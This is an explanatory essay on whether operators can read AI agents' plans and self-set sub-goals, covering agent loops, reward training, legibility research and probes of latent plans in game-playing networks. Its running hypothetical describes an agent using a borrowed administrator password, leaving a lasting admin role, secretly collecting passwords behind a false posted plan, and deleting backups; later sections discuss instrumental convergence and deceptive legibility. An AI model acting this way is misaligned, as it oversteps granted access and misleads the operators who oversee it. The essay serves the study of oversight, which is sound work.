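# Whether people can follow the plans that AI systems make for themselves

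## Agents, plans and the sub-goals they set for themselves

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Most current agents use a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. They write software, search the web and operate other programs. A person supplies the task, but the agent works out most of the steps, including sub-goals the person never mentioned, and may change them several times. The operator is the person or team responsible for the system while it works, with the power to question, correct or stop it. Operators can use that power well only if they can tell what the agent is trying to do.

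People could avoid the difficulty of following an agent's plan by writing out every step beforehand, but then they would hardly need an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify each action on the way. People therefore state an end goal and some constraints and leave the means to the system, which gives up some of their control. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people set most of the end goals, while AI systems have freedom in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans.

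For example, a company's infrastructure team might tell an agent to cut the monthly bill for cloud servers and storage by a fifth without disturbing any service. The agent can read the bills and manage the machines in one account, but it finds that most of the spending is in eleven other accounts, which it cannot open. It decides that it first needs wider access, which the team had not mentioned in its instruction.

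### How the loop runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message into a prompt. The model receives this prompt as tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, and produces more tokens, which software turns back into words. The output is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists every running machine. The harness, not the model, runs the command, then adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another request, by which point it may have made hundreds of tool calls.

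Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. In the cloud case, a tool call returns a refusal for the eleven accounts, the refusal becomes part of the prompt, and the model then reasons about how to get in. The sub-goal may first appear as a few lines of text after an error message.

A model can take into account only what fits in its context window, which is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one query can hold. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, models also recall information less accurately as the window fills. Developers respond by using compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later. An agent can also keep notes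 in files outside the window, so a sub-goal can remain available after the text in which it first appeared is gone. One agent that played the video game Pokémon tracked its aims over thousands of steps, down to how many levels one creature had gained towards a target of ten. After its context was cleared, it read its notes and carried on.

Operators usually work from the transcript, the stored record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results, but parts of it can be encrypted. Bolin's examples show that in Codex, the model's reasoning reaches the user's machine as a short summary and an encrypted block, and that the newer form of compaction produces another encrypted item. Codex also gives the model a tool for recording and updating a task plan. The model must provide the plan when it uses the tool, but an explanation is optional.

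### Training by reward

Much of what an agent does inside this loop comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and a numerical reward makes successful behaviour more likely. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives a compact formal version. At step t the model, here a policy π with adjustable parameters θ, produces a thought and an action aₜ on the basis of the current context, and the environment returns an observation oₜ. A whole run is a trajectory y = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T) with a reward R(y). Training adjusts θ so as to raise

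J(π) = E_q E_y [R(y)],

the average reward over questions q and over the trajectories that the model produces in answering them. In this set-up R(y) depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

When an agent is rewarded only for its final result, two trajectories with the same ending earn the same reward. Suppose developers train an agent to cut costs and reward it only for the amount saved. In one run, the agent asks an administrator for access and waits. In another, it finds a password in a configuration file and uses it. Both runs earn the same reward if they save the same amount. But if waiting sometimes makes the agent run out of time, using the password earns more on average, so training favours it. Developers can also reward intermediate steps. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning as using either task-level or process-level rewards. But someone then has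 to decide which steps deserve credit, which is difficult for steps that nobody foresaw.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts planning among the abilities that such training gives a model, along with tool use and memory. The best-known sign that reward can bring out methods no trainer specified is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without human examples of reasoning, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the required format, and the model began to stop in mid-solution and reconsider, though no rule required this. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers wrote that self-verification and reflection "appeared to emerge organically". But the underlying model had already learned from a great deal of human text, in which people often check their own work, so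 the reward may have strengthened an existing habit. The developers also cautioned that the method depends on a reliable reward; with a poor one, a model can learn to score well without doing what its trainers wanted.

### What makes something a plan

A plan here is a structure of intended steps and sub-goals that guides later action and can be revised. This idea owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as elements of partial plans (Bratman 1987). A year later, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) turned his account into a design for an artificial agent. The design addresses the problem that the world changes while an agent deliberates. A plan reduces the deliberation needed by giving reasoning a definite purpose and excluding options that conflict with what the agent has already settled. The paper uses "plan" only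 for plans that an agent has adopted, while recipes the agent merely knows belong to its "plan library". A language model that can describe twenty ways to save money on cloud services has twenty recipes, but it has a plan only once its further actions follow one of them.

Plans of this kind are partial. Someone may decide to buy a book on the way home without choosing a route or which card to pay with. Plans are also layered, since the agent must fill in the open parts with subplans before acting on them. They are stable but open to revision, because an agent gets no benefit from planning if it reconsiders at every surprise, but will miss changes that matter if it never does. Bratman and colleagues gave their design a separate mechanism that determines when a new problem or opportunity is serious enough to reopen a settled plan.

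In one of their examples, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is compatible with a plan to buy a book, because a credit card would do, but not with a plan to buy the book *with cash*. A conflict may therefore not appear until the details of a plan are filled in. "Cut the bill by a fifth" breaks no company rule, but adding "using the administrator's password" may break several. A team that approved the original plan has not approved this more detailed version.

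Classical AI also had layered plans. Hierarchical planners such as NOAH, from the 1970s, started with an abstract task and replaced it with more detailed sub-tasks until a machine could execute every step. Bratman and colleagues point out that in these planners a partial plan was only a stage in producing a complete one, and they proposed acting on partial plans instead. Language-model agents commonly do this too, so there may be no finished plan for an operator to inspect before the work begins.

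### Sub-goals and the options framework

The standard formal account of a sub-goal comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent finds itself in a state s, takes a single action and receives a reward and a new state. Sutton and colleagues added "options", courses of action that can last for many steps. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

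- I is the set of states in which the option may start;
- π is the policy that selects actions while it runs;
- β(s) is the probability that it ends on reaching state s.

For an option called open-the-door, the initiation set I contains the states in which a door is present, the policy π covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the termination condition β is met once the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, and options may select other options, so the layers of a plan can be defined precisely.

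To define a sub-goal, Sutton and colleagues pick out a set G of states in which the option should end and give each a value g(s). If an option starts at time t and ends k steps later, its worth is the expected value of

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏg(sₜ₊ₖ),

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. The best option for the sub-goal makes this sum as large as possible. They tried the idea in a simulated building of connected rooms, with a value of 1 for reaching a target hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. The agent moved at random, there was no overall goal, and every ordinary reward was zero. The learned values still came reliably close to the correct ones. A sub-goal can therefore direct learning without any larger purpose behind it.

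In the cloud case, G is the set of states in which the agent can open the other accounts. If g is 1 throughout G, gaining access with the administrator's permission has the same value as gaining it with a borrowed password. A designer who cares about the difference has to give the two end states different values or penalize the use of the borrowed password.

Language-model agents seldom have components as clearly defined as I, π and β, but the framework still provides a usable test for telling a sub-goal from a mere step. A sub-goal has a condition that ends it, and different actions can serve it until that condition holds. If an agent's first request for access fails and it tries another way in, access was a sub-goal, but if it continues with the one account it has, the request was only a step.

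### Where a sub-goal comes from

Sutton and colleagues assumed that somebody supplies the sub-goals and left open where they come from. Researchers later proposed ways for a program to find its own, such as looking for states that connect otherwise separate regions, as a doorway does, or states that it visits often only on successful runs. The source of a sub-goal matters a good deal to an operator, and the same sub-goal can come from any of three sources.

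A sub-goal is "self-generated" if it is an intermediate aim that the system came up with itself and that no person or program specified. In our example, the agent decided to get read access to the other accounts only after it met the refusal. The sub-goal would not have been self-generated if the infrastructure team had written "first get read access to the other accounts from the security team" into the task. Nor would it have been if the agent had picked "request access" from a fixed menu supplied by the maker of the cost-cutting tool, alongside procedures such as "find idle machines" and "delete old backups".

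Choosing and inventing can be hard to tell apart. The model was presumably trained on many guides to cloud administration, so in a sense the idea of asking for wider access also came from a library, though a very large one. For oversight, the important difference is whether anyone could have listed the possibilities beforehand. A team can read a menu of thirty procedures and strike out four, but it cannot review everything a model might produce from its training.

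A plan is emergent if nobody specified either its content or its structure, and it arose from training or from interaction between agents. Suppose the harness instructs the model to draw up a numbered plan, and the model writes "obtain wider access" as item two. The model generated that sub-goal itself, but a person prescribed the form of the plan, so the plan as a whole is not emergent. The plan would be emergent if, after many rewarded runs, the agent began every job by widening its access and kept to that order when circumstances changed, even though no instruction or menu called for it.

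A plan can emerge even among agents that set no sub-goals of their own. For example, one agent might have orders to shut down machines that do no work, and another to delete storage that no machine reads. They leave each other notes, and over some weeks they settle into a routine in which each agent's actions enable the other's next step, until they have removed the company's disaster-recovery system. Nobody wrote this routine, although people wrote both aims. Without the notes, or something else that steers what the agents do next, the result would be better called an accident than a plan.

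### Two kinds of recursion

A plan is recursive when a sub-goal has its own plan. For example, to get access to a set of accounts, an agent must find out who owns them, draft a request and check that the new permission works. To find the owner, it may first have to search the company directory. The agent can do all of this in one loop and leave one transcript.

An agent can also start other agents, which makes the system itself recursive. The cost-cutting agent might start eleven sub-agents, one for each account, and allow them to start further agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this as delegating the act of delegation. Either kind of recursion can occur without the other. A single agent can nest its sub-goals six deep, and eleven sub-agents can each carry out a flat list of three steps. Nested sub-goals make one record harder for the operator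 to follow, while sub-agents add more records and may return only summaries. According to Anthropic, such a summary is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, after work that may have used tens of thousands.

### Why the result is not enough

Suppose the bill falls by a fifth. The agent may have asked for access and received it, or used the password from the configuration file. Or it may have created a new administrator role with rights over all twelve accounts and left it in place, where an intruder finds it the following spring. The next invoice shows the same saving in each case. The operator could have prevented the damage when the agent adopted the sub-goal, before there was any result to judge.

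Operators cannot review every intermediate aim in a run of hundreds of tool calls, and an agent that needed approval for each would save them little work, but some aims deserve more attention than others. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish atomic execution, in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it has authority to break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. They also hold that when an agent finds it needs more resources, whoever delegated the task has reason to reconsider the arrangement. The request for wider access is an example. The team may have granted open-ended authority over one account, and pursuing the agent's sub-goal would extend that authority to twelve.

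Wider access would also have helped if the task had been to speed up the company's website or to audit its security. Steve Omohundro and later Nick Bostrom argued that certain sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal, so capable goal-seeking systems will tend to pursue them whatever task people give them. These are usually called instrumental sub-goals, and the tendency to pursue them is called instrumental convergence. The argument does not depend on a system seeking power for its own sake, and it does not establish that any particular agent will behave this way. But it gives operators a reason to check more closely when an agent with a modest task begins to collect permissions. To do that, they need legibility, which is the ability to infer a system's aims and next steps from what they can observe, in time to act.

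## What it means for a plan to be legible

The idea of legibility comes from robotics. When two people clear a table together, each can usually tell early on which plate the other is reaching for. A robot arm that takes the shortest path may leave its human partner guessing until it has almost arrived. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) proposed mathematical models of how an observer makes these guesses. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) combined the models with a method for producing movements that people can read.

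### Inferring the goal from part of a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa call a movement legible if it lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". The observer sees a snippet ξ, which is the movement from the start up to the present moment, and has a set of candidate goals in mind. Bayes' rule gives each goal G a probability:

P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) P(G).

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(ξ | G) is how likely the observed movement would be if G were the goal. The snippet's legibility is the probability of the true goal given the observed movement.

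The difficult part is P(ξ | G). Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement. They give every path a penalty, such as its length, and make paths with larger penalties exponentially less likely. A snippet then supports a goal to the extent that going there through the hand's present position adds little to the penalty for going directly from the starting point.

The same calculation works for an agent's actions. Take the agent that has to cut a company's cloud bill, and suppose the infrastructure team considers two explanations of its behaviour equally likely. Under A, the agent is looking for idle machines to shut down. Under B, it is trying to gain lasting control of all twelve accounts. The agent asks for full administrator rights. Suppose it would do this with probability 0.6 under A, since full rights are the quickest way to find and stop machines, and 0.5 under B.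 The equal priors cancel, so

P(A | full rights) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

The team has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the agent asks instead for read-only access that expires after a day. Even under A this is a less likely request, say 0.3, because the agent would have to come back for permission to shut anything down. Under B it is very unlikely, say 0.05. Then

P(A | read-only access) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

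The second request is less efficient than the first but more legible, because legibility depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, and that ratio has risen from 1.2 to 6.

### Predictability and explicability

Predictability, which is easily confused with legibility, involves the opposite inference, from a known goal to the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the two with handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual scrawl. In the cloud example, a team that knew the agent was looking for idle machines would have predicted the less legible request, the one for full rights.

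Researchers in automated planning added a third notion, explicability, and for some years they used all these words in overlapping ways. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *Explicability?*, sorted them out as follows:

- A plan is explicable to the extent that it matches what the observer expects, given a goal.
- It is predictable to the extent that the observer can tell which of the possible plans for a known goal the agent is carrying out.
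- It is legible to the extent that the observer can tell which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing.

In one set of examples, an agent crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. If several shortest routes lead to the goal, each is explicable to an observer who expects the agent to take a shortest route, but the observer cannot predict which one it will take until its moves have ruled out the others. A plan can also be inexplicable but become predictable once it is under way. One robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall, so it takes a longer route. An observer who does not know about the arm finds this inexplicable, but after the first move only one way of finishing remains, so the observer can predict the rest.

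A plan can also be explicable without being legible. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues) describes a floor manager who watches an office robot and thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. If the robot takes an efficient route that suits both errands, the manager is not surprised but still can't tell which errand it is on. Operators of AI agents are likely to face this often, since reading files and listing machines are normal first steps towards almost any goal.

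Legibility here covers more than the robotics measure, because an operator needs to know both a plan's aim and its next steps. Fisac, Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* with a household robot that helps cook dinner. When the robot picks up a knife, the person beside it needs to know that its aim is to slice vegetables and in what order it will slice them.

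### Planning with an observer in mind

Once legibility is a number, a planner can try to increase it. Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by the probability of the true goal G* at each moment t, averaged with weights f(t) that favour the early part:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

One choice of weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the length of the movement. The planner starts from the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. With one object on the left and the target on the right, the path bends further and further to the right. Animators call this exaggeration, and the planner produces it without being programmed to exaggerate.

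Without a limit, the optimiser can keep exaggerating the path, because in the model a wilder path always makes the true goal slightly more likely. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use a ceiling, β, to limit how inefficient the path can be. They tested seven paths for a moving dot on about 300 people, who stopped the video once they knew where the dot was heading. Scores rose until β reached 40 and then stopped rising. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and named its goal. They answered more accurately and confidently at β = 40 than for either the most efficient path or the wildest one, at β = 320. With the wildest path, people also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal.

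Other researchers have extended the method from movements to sequences of decisions. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, replace the agent's ordinary reward with a legible one. For an action a in a state x, with n as the true goal, it is

r(x, a) = exp(βQₙ(x, a)) / Σₘ exp(βQₘ(x, a)),

where Qₘ(x, a) is the long-run reward that the action would bring if goal m were the true one. β here is a different quantity, which controls how sharply the reward separates the goals. An action earns a high reward if it is much better for the true goal than for the others, and standard methods can then find the best policy. An earlier method kept track of the observer's beliefs over the whole history, and in most of the tests it failed to find a solution within two hours in 40 to 60 per cent of cases. The new one always found a solution.

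Faria and colleagues showed 150 people videos of a robot in a maze with six coloured areas and asked which area it was heading for. People who watched the legible robot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the efficient robot, and took 15.67 seconds on average instead of 18.22. The conditions were favourable, since all six goals were in view and the robot always went to one of them.

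Fisac and colleagues built a planner that looks for a plan whose first few actions make the rest easy to guess. In one layout, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest tour starts at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts at target 1, people can guess that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow. In an online experiment with 200 participants, people anticipated the remaining order significantly better when the robot planned this way. The planner chooses the whole plan, so it may give up a good plan for one that is easier to guess.

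The observer can also be software. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, am I clear?*, simulated pairs of agents in which a follower had to infer the leader's next objective from its moves. In a food-gathering task, pairs with a legible leader did at least as well as pairs with an efficient one. But the follower guessed by Bayesian inference, much as the leader's planner assumed it would, and human observers may not reason that way.

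### What if the observer is wrong about the possible goals?

All these planners need a correct model of what the observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa found such a model hard to obtain when they tested a two-armed robot called HERB. Their model implied that people would expect its hand to move straight to the target, but many did not. They asked five more people what they expected and why, and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, so it would come in from the side. Another expected the robot to grasp the bottle from above. Expectations are probably even harder to model for tasks other than movement. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to guess that people expect a moving robot to prefer short paths, while expectations about how to carry out a task vary widely.

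The planners also need a complete list of candidate goals. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent does. Suppose the cloud agent is actually pursuing a third aim, C, which is to collect the passwords stored in the other accounts so that it never has to ask for access again. Read-only access is enough for that, so let the request have a likelihood of 0.6 under C. If the team had considered all three aims equally likely beforehand, it would have assigned C a probability of 0.63 and A only 0.32 after seeing the request. Because the team never thought of C, it wrongly settles on A, with a probability of 0.86.

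This is usually the case for sub-goals that the agent sets for itself, because the team had no reason to include them when it considered what the agent might be doing.

Sreedharan and colleagues propose adding a hypothesis that none of the observer's explanations is right. It has a small prior, and every possible behaviour has the same low likelihood under it. Suppose this prior is 0.1, the priors for A and B are 0.45 each, and the flat likelihood is 0.01. The agent then does something bizarre, such as renaming every machine in its account, which has a likelihood of 0.001 under A and 0.0001 under B. Without the extra hypothesis, A gets a probability of 0.91, so the action counts as highly legible. With it, A gets only 0.30 and "none of these" gets 0.67. This fits the reaction of the people who watched the wildest path and suspected that the dot was heading for neither goal.

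The extra hypothesis, "none of these", helps only when the behaviour looks strange under every listed goal. The request for read-only access doesn't look strange under all of them, so with the same numbers "none of these" ends up below 1 per cent and the team still believes A. An unlisted sub-goal that the agent pursues through ordinary steps will therefore go unnoticed. A team can reduce the problem by listing the usual instrumental sub-goals from the start, such as gaining access or avoiding shutdown, but it can't list sub-goals that depend on details of the job in the same way.

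### Neighbouring ideas

Several other terms describe what people can know about an AI system, but any of them can apply to a system whose plan is illegible.

*Faithfulness* is how closely a stated reason or plan matches what produced the behaviour. Faithfulness does not apply to a robot arm that states no reasons or plans, but its movement can still be legible. An agent's record of its true reasons would be faithful but not legible if it ran to thousands of lines that its operator had no time to read.

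*Monitorability* is how well a reader of a system's reasoning and actions can predict a given property of its behaviour, such as whether it will use a password that nobody gave it. Researchers can measure this by comparing the predictions with what the system did. But somebody has to choose the property first, so an automated monitor might catch every misuse of a password even if nobody knows what the system is trying to achieve.

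Planning researchers use *interpretability* as a general name for legibility, predictability and explicability together. In the study of neural networks, the word usually refers to understanding the computation inside the model. That understanding could help an operator to recognise a plan, but it is not the same as recognising one. The people who watched Dragan and Srinivasa's robots knew nothing about the software inside them. An engineer might identify what one component of a network does and still not know which machine the agent will shut down next.

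Access to logs is the most basic of these, because an operator who cannot see what an agent did has little evidence of its plan. But even a complete log records only past actions, so someone still has to infer the agent's aim and next step.

### Four hard cases

A plan can be easy to read but false. Suppose the cloud agent posts a plan to request read-only access, list idle machines and ask before shutting any down, but it is actually collecting passwords. The team forms a clear belief from the posted plan, but legibility requires a correct inference, so the plan contributes nothing to it. The team may do better by ignoring the plan and watching which files the agent opens.

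Sreedharan and colleagues note that an observer cannot distinguish behaviour that leads to a true conclusion from behaviour that leads to a false one. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) showed that the mathematics of legibility extends to deception, since a planner can also make a goal the robot does not have seem more probable. Explicability can mislead too, even without bad intent. An agent that always does what people expect may confirm a mistaken belief about how it works, which Sreedharan and colleagues compare to a white lie.

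An operator's confidence is therefore poor evidence of legibility. In the experiments, the researchers set the goal themselves, so they could check every guess against the right answer. When an agent chooses its own sub-goal, there may be no right answer to check against.

A plan can be accurate but too long to read in time. If an agent writes out an accurate plan of 3,000 steps and finishes the work in 40 minutes, an operator who spends five seconds on each step needs just over four hours to read it. Chakraborti and colleagues found surprisingly little research on the limits of the observer's own reasoning, and most of the planners they reviewed model the observer as perfectly rational. Fisac and colleagues expected people to be able to predict only short sequences of remaining actions. Grouping the steps under a dozen headings would make the plan more legible if the headings were accurate,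 but the operator would have to check them or take them on trust.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the final state often reveals an agent's goal, so legibility matters most while the agent is still at work. Dragan and Srinivasa gave more weight to the early part of a movement for this reason. In one of Faria and colleagues' mazes, for example, the most efficient way to goal B runs through goal A, so an observer would naturally guess A until the robot had gone past it.

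For oversight, even their weighting gives too much credit to clarity that comes late. If the cloud agent deletes the company's backups at step 30 and its intention becomes obvious at step 31, the team finds out too late to save them. A measure made for operators would give no weight to anything they learn after the last moment when stopping the agent would help. A plan that is clear only afterwards may still help the team write better instructions for the next run.

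A plan can be clear to an expert but not to the operator. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. Legibility also depends on the observer. Faria and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which a robot served water to three people. Some of its legible movements confused participants because, from where they sat, the robot seemed to be reaching towards somebody else.

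An agent's plan may be clear at a glance to a database engineer, but it is not legible to its operator if the person on duty is a generalist who can't follow it. The company could put the engineer on duty, have the agent describe its steps differently, or train the generalist. Training may help less than one would hope. Dragan and Srinivasa report that practice helped people anticipate a robot's movements, but with severe limitations, especially when the robot moved in unnatural ways.

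### What an operator has to be able to answer

A legible plan must let its operator answer four questions while the work is still going on.

If a plan is legible, a reader can tell which sub-goal the agent is pursuing now and what condition would end that pursuit. "Access to the other accounts" is too vague a sub-goal, because it could mean read-only access for a day or permanent administrator rights.

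A sub-goal normally serves a larger aim, and the operator should be able to see why the agent has it by tracing it back to the assigned task. The robotics measures do not cover this connection, because they stop once the observer has identified the goal. For an agent that forms its own sub-goals, the connection may matter more than the sub-goal itself. The cloud agent might seek the same read-only access to find idle machines or to collect passwords, and the team would permit only the first.

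To follow a plan, the operator needs to know which of the next steps will change something other people depend on, and roughly when those steps will happen. The operator doesn't need to predict every tool call. If the agent has drawn up its plan as a graph of sub-tasks, the links between them can show which steps must come first.

To know where they could stop the agent, the operator has to know which steps are irreversible and what state the system would be in if the agent halted before each of them. Suppose the agent is moving a company's files to cheaper storage. The operator can safely stop it while it is copying, because the originals remain in place. Once it starts deleting the originals, stopping it may leave some files only as unchecked copies.

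## Plans formed inside a network and never written down

An operator can look for answers to these questions in what an agent does and writes. But the model can also hold a plan in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between receiving an input and producing an output. These numbers don't appear in the transcript. Researchers have found such plans in a network that plays a puzzle game, and more limited signs of them in a chess network and in language models.

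### Planning or reacting well

Skilful behaviour is weak evidence of planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out that a network could learn to attack two pieces at once with a knight just from how the position looks, because such attacks often succeed, without representing any later move. A network with enough habits like this could seem to think ahead while only reacting to the current position.

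Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Three tests help to establish this:

- **Decoding:** a researcher who sees only the network's internal states can work out steps that it will take later.
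- **Intervention:** changing those states changes the later behaviour in the corresponding way.
- **Extra time:** the plan improves if the network can compute for longer before it acts.

Decoding a future output from a network's internal states does not by itself show that the network planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone could predict its output far in advance, but it has nothing to plan. Internal states can also contain information that the network never uses. Intervening on those states shows whether the network uses the information, but it might still be following a ready-made routine. Giving the network extra time helps to distinguish planning from such a routine, because a network that looks up a stored response has little to gain from computing for longer.

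### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network called DRC for problems of this kind. DRC is "model-free", meaning it has no separate component for predicting how a move will change the board, and any planning it does has to come from ordinary reinforcement learning. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

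Bush and colleagues looked for plans in this memory with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal states. They first chose a concept that a planner would need. For each square, will the agent push a box off it later in the level, and if so, in which direction will the next push go? The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. They ran the trained agent through 3,000 levels, recorded the 32 activations at every square, and labelled each square according to what the agent went on to do. The probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ, for each answer k. If g is the list of activations at a square, the score for that answer is

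lₖ = wₖ · g,

which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, 160 in all, until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

A probe this small could hardly work out a route through a maze itself, so if it predicts well, the activations must already contain most of the information. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board alone, and these did far worse. When the team drew the predictions for whole boards as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets, although some plans had gaps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar probe on hard levels, and it predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

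### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. At each square along it, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations:

g′ = g + w_never.

At the start of the long route, the researchers added the weights for the direction that leads into it. They did not change the board, and they counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

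They did this for 200 levels where the choice was about the agent's own path, using a second probe trained on the agent's steps, and for another 200 where it was about a box's path. The intervention worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases for the agent, depending on the layer, and in 56, 73 and 81 per cent for the box in the three layers. Random vectors of a similar size worked in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the agent and 4 to 32 per cent for the box.

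These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on hard levels and found that a probe that predicts an agent's steps may be of little use for changing them. Their probe for the agent's own steps scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, but interventions based on it redirected the agent in only 7 per cent of cases. The probe for boxes scored 86, and its interventions worked in 49 per cent of cases. That success rate rose to 82.5 per cent if the researchers accepted any of the three alternative directions for a box, because interventions often failed only when they would have left a box stuck. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Editing an agent's plan at a single moment might therefore not change the outcome for long.

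### Giving the network more time

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The plan they decoded tended to move closer to the agent's later behavior with each tick. In copies of the network saved during training, the ability to benefit from extra time appeared together with the internal representation of the plan, which is consistent with one depending on the other.

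Taufeeque and colleagues found that extra thinking time also prevented mistakes. In some levels, the agent tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which risked blocking the rest of the solution. When it had six steps to think beforehand, it stopped making this mistake. Over a wider set of levels, those six steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, though the gain began to shrink after about 16 thinking steps.

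The agent also learned to gain time without any help. It sometimes walked in circles before moves that it could not undo, and the decoded plan changed 60 per cent faster during this circling than at other times. Most planners for legible robots assume that an observer expects efficient movement, but such an observer would learn little from the circling. The network's activations were much more informative than its behaviour while an operator could still have stopped an irreversible step.

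### How the network builds its plan

Researchers disagreed at first about whether the network searches, meaning that it generates several plans, evaluates them and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues thought it did something close to this. In their examples, the network extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not choose between complete plans in this way.

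Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number for every square. They found that 59 store routes. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Fixed weights extend these routes square by square from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the information that the 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

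This account mostly supports Bush and colleagues. Some interventions had worked badly because the earlier probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues raised the success rate for the agent's own movements from 21 to 53 per cent by changing the route channels directly.

Even with a plan this readable, it was hard to tell what goal the network was pursuing. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training, but the researchers found no penalty for longer routes represented in the route channels. The network generally takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own reasoning, and the goal it has learned differs slightly from the one it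 was trained on. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but nobody could have found it just by reading the routes.

### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that was not built for research. The engine normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. They removed the search program and examined only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

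The researchers used a method called activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards, then ran it again on the original board while replacing the activations for a single square with those from the altered board. If Leela's choice changed, the original activations for that square had held information it needed.

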